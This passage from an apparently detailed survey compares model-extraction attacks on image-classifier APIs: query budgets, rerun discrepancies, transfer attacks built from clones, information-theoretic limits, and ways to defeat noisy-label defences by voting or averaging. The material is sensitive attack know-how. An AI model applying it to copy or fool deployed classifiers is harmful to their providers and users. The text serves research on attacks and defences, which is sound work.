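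This saving is for soft labels, and part of E3 depends on them. Before training, Zhu and colleagues soften the victim's probabilities by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the victim returns 0.99 for "cat", 0.009 for "dog" and 0.001 for "truck". With τ = 10, these become 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, and the clone learns clearly that the cat looks more like a dog than a truck. (E3 uses a τ of 1,000 in this setting.) A hard label is equivalent to probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, which stay the same for any τ.

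Zhu and colleagues did not test E3 with labels only, so its 100,000 queries can't be used to estimate how many an attacker would need against an API that returns only a label such as "cat". In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues claim more broadly that even an attacker in the most limited data-free scenario doesn't need millions of queries. They recommend looking for more complex data rather than a more complex clone, provided that the clone's architecture is appropriate. That condition matters, because when Sanyal and colleagues used ten classes of photographs and varied only the clone, accuracy ranged from 62.64% for a half-width AlexNet to 84.50% for GoogLeNet.

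### Pictures made from text prompts

Text-to-image models can produce the photographs an attacker lacks. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a written prompt. An attacker who knows that the API returns the label "frog" can prompt the model for pictures of frogs, without using any queries to train a generator to produce them.

*Towards few-call model stealing via active self-paced knowledge distillation* (Hondru and Ionescu, 2025) also reduces the number of labels requested from the victim. The attacker generates a set of pictures, sends the victim only some of them and labels the rest by matching each to its nearest neighbour, according to *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who made 10,000 pictures and queried 1,000 would get nine-tenths of the training labels without querying the victim. Those labels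 are likely to be least reliable near the victim's decision boundaries, where two similar pictures can belong to different classes.

Zhuang and colleagues object that such attacks depend on class names or on prompts that a person writes. A name such as "annual crop" doesn't tell the generator that the victim expects a satellite picture. Their own attack, Stealix, finds its prompts automatically. It assumes that the victim returns only the top label and that the attacker has one real image of each class. For each class it repeats three steps:

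1. **Refine the prompts.** A vision-language model, which measures how well a text fits a picture, adjusts each prompt to fit the real image and an earlier generated picture that the victim assigned to the class, and to avoid features of one that the victim assigned elsewhere. If the failed picture of a bottle shows a pool, the new prompt moves away from "pool".
2. **Test the prompts.** Stable Diffusion makes pictures from each prompt, and the victim labels them. A prompt scores well if the victim consistently assigns its pictures to the intended class.
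3. **Breed.** A genetic algorithm uses these scores to choose and recombine the images from which the next prompts will come.

Stealix scores prompts rather than single pictures, which avoids the problem that labels cause for Black-Box Ripper. A single label shows only whether the victim recognised a picture, but the attacker can compare two prompts by counting how many pictures from each are recognised. If the victim recognises seven out of ten from one prompt and four out of ten from another, the first prompt is better. The attacker also trains the clone on these pictures, so the scoring takes no extra queries.

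Zhuang and colleagues set the query budget per class, so 100 queries per class would mean 1,000 for the ten-class image API. They report that at the same low budget, Stealix improved the clone's accuracy by up to 22.2% over methods that use class names or hand-written prompts. But Stealix needs a real image of each class. Ten photographs are easy to find for classes like cats and trucks, but they come from the victim's own subject area, so Stealix is closer to Papernot and colleagues' attack with 100 hand-drawn digits than to a data-free attack.

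### DiMEx and the entropy of a label

DiMEx has no real images to start from and searches Stable Diffusion's internal codes instead of its prompts. Stable Diffusion builds a picture from a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, or 16,384 in all. That is more than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so Thesia and Suthar search a much smaller space of vectors θ and convert each into a full code z with a fixed random matrix A:

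z = Aθ

DiMEx chooses each code θ by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the highest value of a function using few tests. The attacker keeps a statistical estimate of the function at every untested point, tests a promising one and updates the estimate. Around each chosen code, DiMEx makes a set of slightly altered codes, turns them into pictures and sends these to the victim. It tries to maximise the entropy of the victim's answer. This makes sense when the victim returns probabilities, because the pictures with the most uncertain answers lie close to a decision boundary.

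With labels only, the entropy is 0 for every picture because all the probability goes to one class. Every test returns the same value, so the attacker learns nothing about where to look next. Bayesian optimisation would then typically spread its tests over untried regions, much like random sampling. Yet Thesia and Suthar state that their victim models return only the top class, and they report separate results for hard labels.

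At least two changes could have repaired the method. The attacker could maximise the entropy of the clone's prediction, as Yuan and colleagues did in DFHL-RS, or count how many different labels the victim gives within one cloud. The preprint describes neither, and its algorithm computes the entropy from the victim's output alone. The algorithm also uses the victim's answer at the centre of each cloud, although the text says the attacker doesn't query that point, so the published query counts may be slightly low.

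The reported hard-label results below are for ResNet-34 victims and ResNet-18 clones. The figures show how often the clone and victim agree, presumably on each dataset's test images. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and STL-10 contains 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
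| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| GTSRB | 55.4% | 86.3% | 96.1% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |

If these figures hold up, DiMEx needs far fewer labels than QEDG, which trains its generator from scratch. On CIFAR-10, QEDG used 30,000 labels to reach a kappa of 0.39, or about 45% agreement, and DiMEx came within 4 points of that agreement with 2,000. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. At 100,000 labels, at least one of the attacks Thesia and Suthar ran for comparison beat DiMEx on four of the five datasets.

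The clones could be as good as reported even if the search is blind, because Stable Diffusion produces picture-like images whatever input it is given. Thesia and Suthar don't report a test that sends the victim random images from the same generator, which would show how much the search contributes. They also claim that DiMEx produces digit-like shapes for SVHN in its first round. The victim has returned no answers by then and the published algorithm includes no text prompt, so something the preprint omits must have steered the generator towards digits.

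The preprint also doesn't report whether the clones were pretrained on ImageNet, as all the victims were. A pretrained clone would already recognise edges, textures and many objects, so it could learn far more from 2,000 labels than a clone that started with random weights.

### When borrowed images fail

Truong and colleagues developed DFME because they had found that borrowed images work for copying a model only if they are close to the victim's training data. Later results suggest that the match can be loose for everyday photographs, since images of furniture and flowers helped to copy a classifier of animals and vehicles. The match must be closer when the victim's images look unlike any ordinary photograph.

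On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, DFMS-HL used CIFAR-10 photographs as its reference images and produced a clone with 81.98% accuracy. IDEAL reached 86.14% with 100,000 label-only queries and no borrowed images. The two attacks targeted different victim models, but these results give no sign that the photographs helped.

Satellite images are a harder case. When Zhuang and colleagues tried to copy a satellite image classifier, the clone did badly whether they queried the victim with CIFAR-10 photographs or with Stable Diffusion images generated from hand-written prompts. The satellite dataset EuroSAT has ten classes, including "highway", "pasture" and "river". A prompt with the word "highway" will probably produce a road seen from the ground, while the victim was trained only on roads seen from above. Stealix starts with one real image per class because that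 corrects the mismatch.

Medical scans should be harder still, because the attacker may not know what distinguishes the classes and a generator trained on web pictures may not reproduce that difference correctly. Thesia and Suthar say that an attack like theirs is needed in fields such as medical and industrial imaging, where no suitable public pictures exist. But they tested DiMEx only on house numbers, everyday objects and traffic signs, which are all common in web photographs.

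## Why do published query counts disagree, and what counts as enough?

Three teams report very different CIFAR-10 results for DFME, the attack that estimates the victim's gradients. Truong and colleagues, who designed it, reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries that returned probabilities. Pei and colleagues ran it with 250,000 queries and got 12.35%, hardly better than guessing. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement after 100,000 queries that returned labels.

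The 12.35% is normal for such an early stage of the attack, but the 85.2% is hard to believe. Other counts disagree because researchers change the victim model, the settings or the way they count queries when they rerun another team's attack. The number of queries needed also depends on the attacker's purpose, since a clone that gets most images wrong can still help the attacker make the victim misclassify images.

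### DFME in the hands of different teams

| Who ran DFME | Victim's answer | Queries | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 88.1% accuracy |
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 89.9% accuracy |
| Miura and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 80.6% accuracy |
| Zhu and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 40.61% accuracy |
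| Nguyen and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 59.09% accuracy |
| The Dual Students team | Label | 20 million | 68.40% accuracy |
| Pei and colleagues | Label | 250,000 | 12.35% accuracy |
| Thesia and Suthar | Label | 100,000 | 85.2% agreement |

Accuracy ranged from 40.61% to 88.1% even with the same query budget and the same kind of answer. The victims were not all identical, but these reruns support Truong and colleagues' warning that the attack is sensitive to its settings.

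The low score that Pei and colleagues report is consistent with the original result. DFME uses 1,792 queries per training round, so 250,000 queries allow 139 rounds, while 20 million allow about 11,000. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack with probabilities, the clone averaged only 22.94% over the first 7.5 million queries. Pei and colleagues gave the attacker only labels, which provide DFME with almost no usable gradient.

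The early part of a long run also doesn't show how well a clone would do on a small budget. Truong and colleagues multiply the clone's learning rate, which sets how far its weights move at each step, by 0.3 after 10%, 30% and 50% of the planned training. After 250,000 queries, a run planned for 20 million still has its initial learning rate, while a run planned for 250,000 has gone through all three reductions.

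The figure from Thesia and Suthar is much harder to explain. Truong and colleagues needed 10.04 million queries to reach 85% accuracy, about a hundred times as many, even though they received probabilities, which carry more information than labels. With the original settings, 100,000 queries allow 55 rounds, or about 280 training steps for the clone. Thesia and Suthar also report 62.3% agreement after 10,000 labels, but the generator has barely begun to learn after the five rounds those allow.

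Several differences between the experiments could account for part of the gap:

- **Metric.** Agreement can be higher than accuracy, but only by a limited amount. If the victim is 95% accurate, a clone that agrees with it on 85.2% of the test images must be at least 80.2% accurate.
- **Architecture.** All three teams copied a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18, so this explains little.
- **Pretraining.** Thesia and Suthar started their victims from ImageNet weights. They cite work by Raj and colleagues, who found that victims built on large pretrained vision transformers are easier to steal than conventional networks. A ResNet-34 is a conventional network, however. If the clones were pretrained too, that would probably help more, but the preprint doesn't specify how they started.
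- **Tuning.** The preprint gives no settings for DFME, so nobody can check whether the attack was the one that Truong and colleagues designed.

The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, has other faults. It lists random noise among the attacks used for comparison, but the results table has no row for it. The table instead includes BESA, which the preprint's overview describes as an attack that requires existing queries and targets encoders (networks that turn images into numerical features). The reference list gives the wrong authors for DaST and the wrong co-authors for DisGUIDE. The 85.2% needs independent confirmation before anyone uses it as evidence that DFME works with 100,000 labels, although these errors don't prove that the numbers are wrong. The DiMEx figures come from the same table and need the same caution.

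### Rerunning a rival's attack

Pei and colleagues also used ResNet-34 victims and ResNet-18 clones to rerun three label-only attacks that they wanted QEDG to beat. All of the clones did much worse than the attacks' designers had reported.

| Attack and dataset | Designers' result | Result in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| IDEAL, MNIST | 96.32% with 25,000 queries | 58.82% with 20,000 queries |
| IDEAL, SVHN | 87.65% with 100,000 queries | 60.71% with 50,000 queries |
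| IDEAL, CIFAR-10 | 68.82% with 250,000 queries | 33.88% with 50,000 queries |
| DFTA, CIFAR-10 | 61.9% with 60,000 queries | 39.45% with 50,000 queries |
| DFHL-RS, CIFAR-10 | 77.86% with 38.4 million queries | 34.82% with 1 million queries |

On CIFAR-10, IDEAL had only a fifth of its original budget, so a large drop is unsurprising. On MNIST the budgets were close, but accuracy still fell by more than 37 points. The victim in IDEAL's original MNIST test was a LeNet, a small network for reading digits, and accuracy fell to 88.41% when the victim was a multilayer perceptron instead. Changing the victim can therefore matter a good deal, though this example explains only 8 of the 37 points.

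DFTA lost 22 points with nearly the same budget. Part of that drop could come from how queries were counted. The published 60,000 may leave out DFTA's queries for altered images, and the true total could be as high as 120,000. If it was that high, a rerun that counted every query would have had less than half as many queries as the original.

The comparison with DFHL-RS is weak evidence of how well that attack works. With its original settings, DFHL-RS sends the victim 128,000 images to label in each of 300 rounds, so a budget of 1 million queries would run out in the eighth round. It was also originally tested on a victim trained to resist altered images, and copying such a model is a different task from copying an ordinary classifier.

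The reruns gave every rival an advantage by allowing it more queries than QEDG on the same dataset. But Pei and colleagues tuned QEDG's loss weights through tests on MNIST. If the rivals kept settings that their designers had chosen for other victims and larger budgets, the comparison still favoured QEDG.

Such drops are common. DFME, DFMS-HL and DisGUIDE all scored lower when other teams reran them with at least as many queries as their designers had used. An attacker who uses a published method on an unfamiliar victim is in much the same position as these teams, and should probably expect results closer to theirs than to the designers'. The attacker also has no test images for checking whether a setting is wrong.

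### Choosing a clone without test images

Without test images, an attacker also can't tell which checkpoint, or saved version of the clone, to keep at the end of an attack. The choice matters because accuracy can swing widely from one checkpoint to the next. In the rerun of DisGUIDE by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy differed by more than 22 points between two checkpoints 1.4 million queries apart. They tested the clone every 200 rounds, or about 195 times in a run of 10 million queries. Reporting the best of those scores would overstate the accuracy an attacker could expect.

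Counts of the queries needed to reach a given accuracy have the same weakness, since counting usually stops at the first checkpoint that passes that accuracy. Truong and colleagues counted how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy with different numbers of test directions. It needed 16.33 million with five directions but only 13.80 million with eight, although using eight requires more queries per image. A difference of 2 or 3 million queries may therefore be just chance variation between runs.

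Nguyen and colleagues designed MetaDFME to reduce the swings by changing the generator more gradually. They averaged the clone's accuracy over each quarter of the query budget to estimate what an attacker would get by stopping at an arbitrary moment. The averages below are for CIFAR-10 with 10 million label-only queries, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
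|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
| Last quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |
| Final clone | 81.82% | 85.24% |

MetaDFME helps most in the middle of the attack. An attacker who stopped in the second quarter would gain about 15 points from it on average, but only 2 in the last quarter. On CIFAR-100 the advantage lasts longer, and MetaDFME still averages 55.54% in the last quarter, compared with 46.47% for the baseline.

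The narrow intervals can mislead because they show how precisely the researchers know the average, not how far a single checkpoint can fall below it. DisGUIDE's interval for the third quarter is only ±0.80, yet one checkpoint in that quarter had an accuracy of 51.43%. The lowest score in each quarter would be more useful to someone who has to stop without knowing the model's accuracy.

MetaDFME's advantage also depends on how many steps per round it trains the temporary copy of the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tried one, two and five steps, and the final clones reached 81.00%, 85.24% and 83.22%. With one step, MetaDFME does no better than DisGUIDE. They chose two steps after seeing these scores, which took three full attacks and a set of test images. An attacker can copy the published choice but can't check that it suits another victim.

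More queries don't always improve the clone. On MNIST, DFME averaged 58.92% in the third quarter of a 3-million-query run and 56.51% in the last, finishing at 55.77%. MetaDFME's average fell from 91.25% in the second quarter to 90.41% in the last.

An attacker can check the clone without extra queries. Each new batch of images needs labels from the target anyway, so the attacker can compare those labels with the clone's predictions before training on them. But most generators are designed to produce images that are hard for the clone, and the kind of image keeps changing. Low agreement on a batch could mean that the clone is poor or that the generator has produced hard images.

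### Standards for comparing attacks

Oliynyk and colleagues examined the design of 47 attacks on image classifiers and made recommendations for future papers. They first ask researchers to state what the attacker knows, including the data, the type of answer, the victim's architecture and any pretrained models. Only 18 of the 47 say whether the clone started from pretrained weights, and only 7 say whether the victim did.

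They then recommend comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. Sorting the papers by data, type of answer and whether the two architectures matched gave 24 combinations. No combination contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none. By this standard, DFME with probabilities should not be compared with an attack that sees only labels, although several papers make that comparison.

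Oliynyk and colleagues recommend measuring success by both the stolen model's accuracy and its agreement with the victim, reporting the victim's accuracy as well, and leaving the standard test set unchanged. They also recommend testing a new attack with each part removed in turn, publishing the code, and reporting failures.

They advise separating the query budget, which is the most queries an attacker may use, from the number of queries the attack actually needs, because papers often confuse the two. DisGUIDE, for example, had a budget of 8 million on CIFAR-10 but matched the published DFMS-HL accuracy after about 4 million. If the attacker asks the victim to label a validation set, which is a separate set of images for checking progress, those queries should count towards the budget. Published counts can also leave out start-up queries. Sanyal and colleagues set a limit of 8 million for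 the main stage of DFMS-HL, which excludes the 100,000 labels for its two starting clones.

A raw count also ignores how hard the victim is to copy, so the same count can be high for one victim and low for another. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the count by the number of training images or weights the victim has. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so DFMS-HL uses 160 queries per training image, DFME uses 400 and QEDG uses 0.6. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so DFMS-HL uses roughly 0.4 queries per weight, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used 100 per weight on their tiny networks.

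The counts would also be more reliable if researchers fixed the stopping point before starting, repeated each attack several times, and published the spread.

The next table lists the main results on CIFAR-10. A percentage after a victim's name is the victim's accuracy. Most clones are ResNet-18s, but ZSDB3KD used a half-width AlexNet.

| Attack | Queries | Victim's answer | Victim | Attacker's images | Result |
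|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMEx | 10,000 | Label | ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet | Made with Stable Diffusion | 68.9% agreement |
| QEDG | 30,000 | Label | ResNet-34 | Generated from scratch | 43.86% accuracy, kappa 0.39 |
| DFTA | 60,000, possibly up to 120,000 | Label (presumably) | ResNet-34 | Generated from scratch | 61.9% accuracy |
| E3 | 100,000 | Probabilities | ResNet-34 | ImageNet photographs | 94.01% accuracy |
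| IDEAL | 250,000 | Label | ResNet-34, 93.85% | Generated from scratch | 68.82% accuracy |
| DFMS-HL | 8 million | Label | ResNet-34, 95.59% | Generated, modelled on drawn shapes | 84.51% accuracy |
| DFMS-HL | 8 million | Label | ResNet-34, 95.59% | Generated, modelled on photographs from 40 other classes | 92.06% accuracy |
| DisGUIDE | 8 million | Label | ResNet-34, about 95.5% | Generated from scratch | 87.93% accuracy |
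| MetaDFME | 10 million | Label | ResNet-34, 95.55% | Generated from scratch | 85.24% accuracy |
| DFME | 20 million | Probabilities | ResNet-34, 95.5% | Generated from scratch | 88.1% accuracy |
| DFHL-RS | 38.4 million | Label | ResNet-18 trained to resist altered images, 82.57% | Generated from scratch | 77.86% accuracy |
| ZSDB3KD | About 4 billion (rough estimate) | Label | AlexNet, 79.30% | Altered random noise | 59.46% accuracy |

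Small differences between rows of the table mean little. MetaDFME did better than DisGUIDE when Nguyen and colleagues tested both under the same conditions, although the table shows DisGUIDE ahead with fewer queries. Differences as large as the one between QEDG and DFMS-HL are more trustworthy. Without borrowed images, no label-only attack in the table is reported to have passed 70% accuracy with fewer than a million queries.

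### Fooling the victim takes fewer queries

An attacker who wants to sell the clone needs one that is nearly as accurate as the victim. A less accurate clone is enough for a transfer attack, which uses the clone to fool the victim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the wrong label the attacker chose, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat.

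Pei and colleagues tested both kinds on images the victim had classified correctly. They altered the images with three standard methods. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel in a single step, while the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent take many small steps. On colour images they allowed changes of up to 32/255 per pixel, about an eighth of the full brightness range. The ranges below cover all three methods on CIFAR-10.

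| Attack that produced the clone | Clone accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 11.92% | 43–59% | 10–11% |
| DFME | 12.35% | 49–60% | 10–11% |
| IDEAL | 33.88% | 68–71% | 15–31% |
| DFHL-RS | 34.82% | 72–74% | 22–31% |
| DFTA | 39.45% | 72–78% | 15–30% |
| QEDG | 43.86% | 73–79% | 15–32% |

After 30,000 queries, QEDG's clone misclassifies more than half of its pictures, yet about three-quarters of the untargeted attacks built on it succeed. DaST's clone learned almost nothing, with a kappa of 0.02, but the victim still misclassified about half of the images altered using it. Changes as large as 32/255 evidently cause errors even when the clone gives almost no useful guidance. Attack success rates are higher with QEDG's clone than with DaST's, by 14 points for the single-step method and about 31 to 33 points for the other two.

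Targeted attacks separate useful clones from useless ones more clearly. With ten classes, a random label would match the attacker's chosen one about 10% of the time, and attacks using the DaST and DFME clones did no better. For these two, the targeted tests list 1 million queries instead of 250,000. The best success rates with the other clones were 30% to 32%, so an attacker who needs a specific wrong label would fail about two times out of three with any of them. Raising a clone's accuracy from 33.88% to 43.86% added only about a percentage point to the best rate.

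Results vary considerably with the number of classes and the type of image. On CIFAR-100, untargeted attacks from every clone succeeded at least 87% of the time. DaST did about as well as QEDG, presumably because a large change can push an image into any of 99 wrong classes. On MNIST, where the limit was 0.3 of the brightness range, images from the DaST clone succeeded only 4% to 12% of the time, compared with 41% to 50% for a QEDG clone trained on 5,000 labels. Targeted attacks worked best on SVHN's house numbers, where QEDG's succeeded up to 64% of the time.

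Another test by Pei and colleagues shows that untargeted success follows accuracy only loosely. When they removed parts of QEDG, the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied between 23.1% and 43.8%, but the success rate varied only between 67.9% and 72.9%.

Transfer rates from different papers are even harder to compare than accuracies. Among 12 papers that report them, Oliynyk and colleagues found limits on the change per pixel from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger changes generally make success easier. But the limit doesn't explain all the differences in transfer rates. DFTA's designers reported 98.0% success with changes of up to 8/255, while Pei and colleagues got at most 78% from the same attack with a limit four times as large. Pei and colleagues' DFTA clone was less accurate, and they may have prepared the altered images differently.

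Instead of building a clone, an attacker can query the victim directly to alter each image. Pei and colleagues note that such attacks need thousands of queries when the victim returns only labels. At 3,000 queries per image, attacking ten images would take 30,000 queries, which is QEDG's whole budget. Beyond ten images, the clone needs fewer queries in total because each further attempt takes only one, although about a quarter of the untargeted attempts fail.

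An attacker who wants a working classifier may not need to copy all of the victim's classes. Okada and colleagues, as cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, trained clones to copy a victim on only some of its classes. With the same number of queries, these clones scored higher on their smaller task than clones trained to copy every class.

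## Is there a smallest number of queries that suffices?

There is a minimum for the simplest classifiers, and some attacks come close to it. An attacker needs at least about 840 labels to copy a linear classifier with 64 inputs almost exactly, and one attack used 900. Nobody has derived a comparable minimum for the deep networks behind image APIs. Existing results for these networks either count differences between models that an attacker can ignore, or cover worst cases much harder than an ordinary image classifier.

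### Counting the possible answers

Each query to the ten-class image API returns one of ten labels. Two queries can return 100 different pairs of labels, and Q queries can return 10^Q different sequences. To tell N possible models apart, an attacker needs a different sequence for each, even if earlier answers guide the later queries. With K classes, this means:

K^Q ≥ N, so Q ≥ log₂ N / log₂ K

Each label from a K-class model carries at most log₂ K bits of information, or 3.32 bits with ten classes. QEDG's 30,000 labels on CIFAR-10 carry at most about 100,000 bits, and the 8 million labels of DFMS-HL carry at most about 27 million.

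The 21 million weights of a ResNet-34, stored at 32 bits each, take up 672 million bits. If every setting of the weights gave a different classifier, finding the right one would take at least 200 million queries. But many settings give the same classifier. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that in a common type of network, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the output. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change it either. The number of different classifiers, N, is therefore smaller than the number of weight settings, but nobody knows how much smaller.

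The bound also applies only to exact identification. An attacker who wants a clone that is right nine times out of ten can use any of a vast number of models. For example, suppose a classifier labels every number between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high", depending on which side of a hidden threshold the number falls. The threshold could be at infinitely many places, so no finite number of labels can identify it exactly, but ten labels are enough to find it to within 0.001.

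Real attacks also get less from each label than the maximum. A label carries the full 3.32 bits only if all ten answers are equally likely. If the attacker is already 90% sure that the answer will be "cat", and the other nine labels share the remaining 10% equally, the answer carries 0.79 bits on average. This also shows why images that the clone classifies confidently are poor queries.

### Choosing the inputs

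The attacker finds the threshold by bisection, which ZSDB3KD also uses to locate a boundary. Each answer halves the interval that contains the threshold, so after ten queries the interval is 1/1,024 wide. With random inputs, the attacker would need on the order of 1,000 queries before two were likely to fall that close to the threshold, one on each side.

Bisection is a simple case of active learning. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) argue in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that model stealing is essentially the same problem. They focus on query synthesis, in which the learner makes up inputs, as a data-free attacker must, rather than choosing them from a pool. Suppose a query-synthesis method needs q(ε, δ) labels to get within error ε of the true model, with failure probability at most δ. An attacker can run the same method against an API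 with the same number of queries and the same chance of success. The attacker must know what type of model the victim is, but needs no data.

Precise results exist for linear classifiers, which label an input x of d numbers by the sign of w·x. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure the error ε as the distance between the true w and the attacker's estimate, with both scaled to length 1. According to classical theory, learning from randomly drawn examples requires a number of labels proportional to d/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. In experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, a query-synthesis method needed only about 2d log(1/ε) labels.

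When Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran this method on a classifier of handwritten digits with d = 64, it took 900 queries to reach an error of 0.0001. These would have cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time. Little room is left for improvement, because roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) directions differ by ε or more, and telling them apart with two labels takes at least 63 × log₂ 10,000, or about 840, queries.

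The number of queries needed to copy more complicated models varies widely. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also copied kernel support vector machines, which draw curved boundaries between two classes. They generated random points and queried only the one about which the current clone was least certain. On four datasets this took between 48 and 1,001 queries, at most a fifth as many as an earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues. On three of the datasets, however, the clones were about 3 to 4 points less accurate than those from the earlier method.

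Decision trees took many more queries to steal. One trained on census data took 244,188 with labels only, compared with 18,323 when the API also revealed which branch had produced each answer.

An active learner has almost no advantage against some models. Bisection works because either answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, but Jagielski and colleagues describe a class of small networks whose output is zero except in one tiny region of the input space. If each input can take p values, a network with two layers of 3k neurons can hide a region that occupies a fraction p^−k of the space. Finding that region can take on the order of p^k queries, even if the API returns the full scores.

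With 256 brightness levels and k = 10, the search takes about 10^24 queries, because each failed query rules out only one place. Counting the possible places would suggest that 80 yes-or-no answers are enough, since 2^80 is about 10^24. But an attacker could skip the search and submit a clone that always returns zero, which would be wrong on only about one input in 10^24.

### Can wrong answers prevent stealing?

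Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that occasionally returning a wrong label does not disrupt these methods if the errors are random and every input has a better than even chance of a correct answer. Pei and colleagues later state nearly the same theorem, with the same formula, as the theoretical analysis of QEDG.

Suppose an attacker has a method that needs q correct labels and fails with probability at most δ. The victim now returns a wrong label with a probability of at most φ, where φ is below 1/2. The attacker can still succeed with probability at least 1 − 2δ by using this many queries:

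Q = 8q ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2φ)²

The attacker sends each input R times and takes the most common answer as the true label. By a standard result about repeated trials, the probability that this vote is wrong is at most:

exp(−R(1/2 − φ)²/2)

All q votes must be right, so the attacker chooses R large enough that q times this probability is at most δ. Solving for R gives 8 ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2φ)², and multiplying by q gives the formula for Q.

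For q = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Largest chance of a wrong label (φ) | Repeats of each input | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 0.98 million |
| 0.25 | 391 | 3.9 million |
| 0.4 | about 2,440 | 24 million |

These totals are enough to succeed, but they are not minimums. With no wrong labels, the attacker could send each input once and stop at 10,000 queries, so the total in the first row is higher only because the proof is loose. Pei and colleagues assume that φ is above zero, so that row shows the limit as the noise approaches zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a tighter standard bound on the same vote, would cut every total in the table to a quarter.

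Methods designed for noise need even fewer queries. When the API flipped 40% of the labels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied the 64-input digit classifier with 36,546 queries, at a cost of $3.65. That is about 40 times the 900 queries needed without noise, but applying the formula to those 900 with δ = 0.05 would give about 1.8 million. Their method splits the problem into 63 smaller ones and tolerates wrong answers as it searches, so it doesn't need to settle every label by a vote. However, the attacker must know the noise rate in advance.

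The limit of 1/2 applies only to two classes. With ten classes, the correct label could still win the vote even if the API returned a wrong label 60% of the time. If the errors were spread evenly, the API would return the correct label 40% of the time and each wrong label less than 7% of the time.

### When the wrong answer never changes

The vote works only if the API draws a fresh error each time an input is repeated. Neither paper states this as a separate condition, but both proofs apply a Chernoff bound to the repeated answers, which requires them to be independent. A provider could store the first answer to each image, or calculate the error from the image. The API would then return the same wrong label all 391 times, and the vote would not correct it.

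The theorem does not cover such a defence. If the API always returns the same wrong label for an image, the probability of an error on that image is 1, not φ, even if the API is wrong on only a quarter of all images.

The theorem doesn't describe QEDG as Pei and colleagues run it, either. Their proof counts flipped and rotated copies among the repeats, but QEDG never sends these copies to the victim, so if the original label is wrong, every copy's label is wrong too.

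Stealing is still possible with fixed errors. If the wrong labels are scattered at random among the images, the attacker can send many different images instead of repeating one, and the errors will partly cancel out in training.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this kind of averaging against a subtler defence, also by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, for linear classifiers. The server draws a slightly different classifier for every query, so its answers are reliable far from the decision boundary and close to a coin toss near it. The active-learning attacks failed because they placed most of their queries near the boundary. A much simpler attack succeeded:

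1. The attacker draws random inputs xᵢ, all of length 1, and queries each once.
2. The victim's answers yᵢ are +1 or −1, and the attacker adds up the products yᵢxᵢ.
3. The direction of the sum is the estimate of w.

Contributions along w add up because the victim's answer is right more often than not, while those at right angles to w are equally likely to be positive or negative and tend to cancel. The attack needed up to 10,000 queries to reach an error of 0.1 and about 10 million to reach 0.001, so the defence made a precise copy require far more queries but did not rule one out. The attack never repeats an input, so storing the first answer to each input and reusing it would not have helped the server.

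These results led Chandrasekaran and colleagues to suggest that there is "no free lunch" for the defender, who may have to give up accuracy to prevent stealing. In a two-class problem, a server that is right more than half the time on every input is open to the voting attack, and one that is wrong at least half the time is useless. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave the design of a good defence open and recommend making the errors depend on the input, so Sanyal and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the paper as proof that model stealing is inevitable.

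For data-free attacks, the weak point in the argument is the phrase "every input". Customers send photographs of cats and trucks, while the attacker sends generated images that may not resemble any real object. If an API could distinguish the two, it could give consistently wrong answers to the generated images and still serve its customers well.

### How far synthetic images are from real ones

Even with correct labels, a clone that matches the victim on generated images may fail on photographs. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, a paper on defending models against stealing, limit how large this difference can be:

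|loss on real inputs − loss on synthetic inputs| ≤ 2ρS × W₁

The loss measures how much the clone and victim disagree, averaged over each set of inputs. S is the most that either model's output can change per unit change in the input, and ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the outputs. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of inputs, which is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing the synthetic images with the real ones.

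The proof first bounds the difference in loss within one pair. If a real image and its synthetic partner are a distance r apart, each model's output differs between them by at most S × r. The loss depends on both models' outputs, so it differs by at most 2ρS × r. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

More queries can lower the clone's loss on synthetic images, but they can't lower the right-hand side of the inequality unless the generator also improves. This fits the plateau Sanyal and colleagues saw in DFMS-HL, where more labels stopped helping. But the bound is too loose to predict where a plateau will occur.

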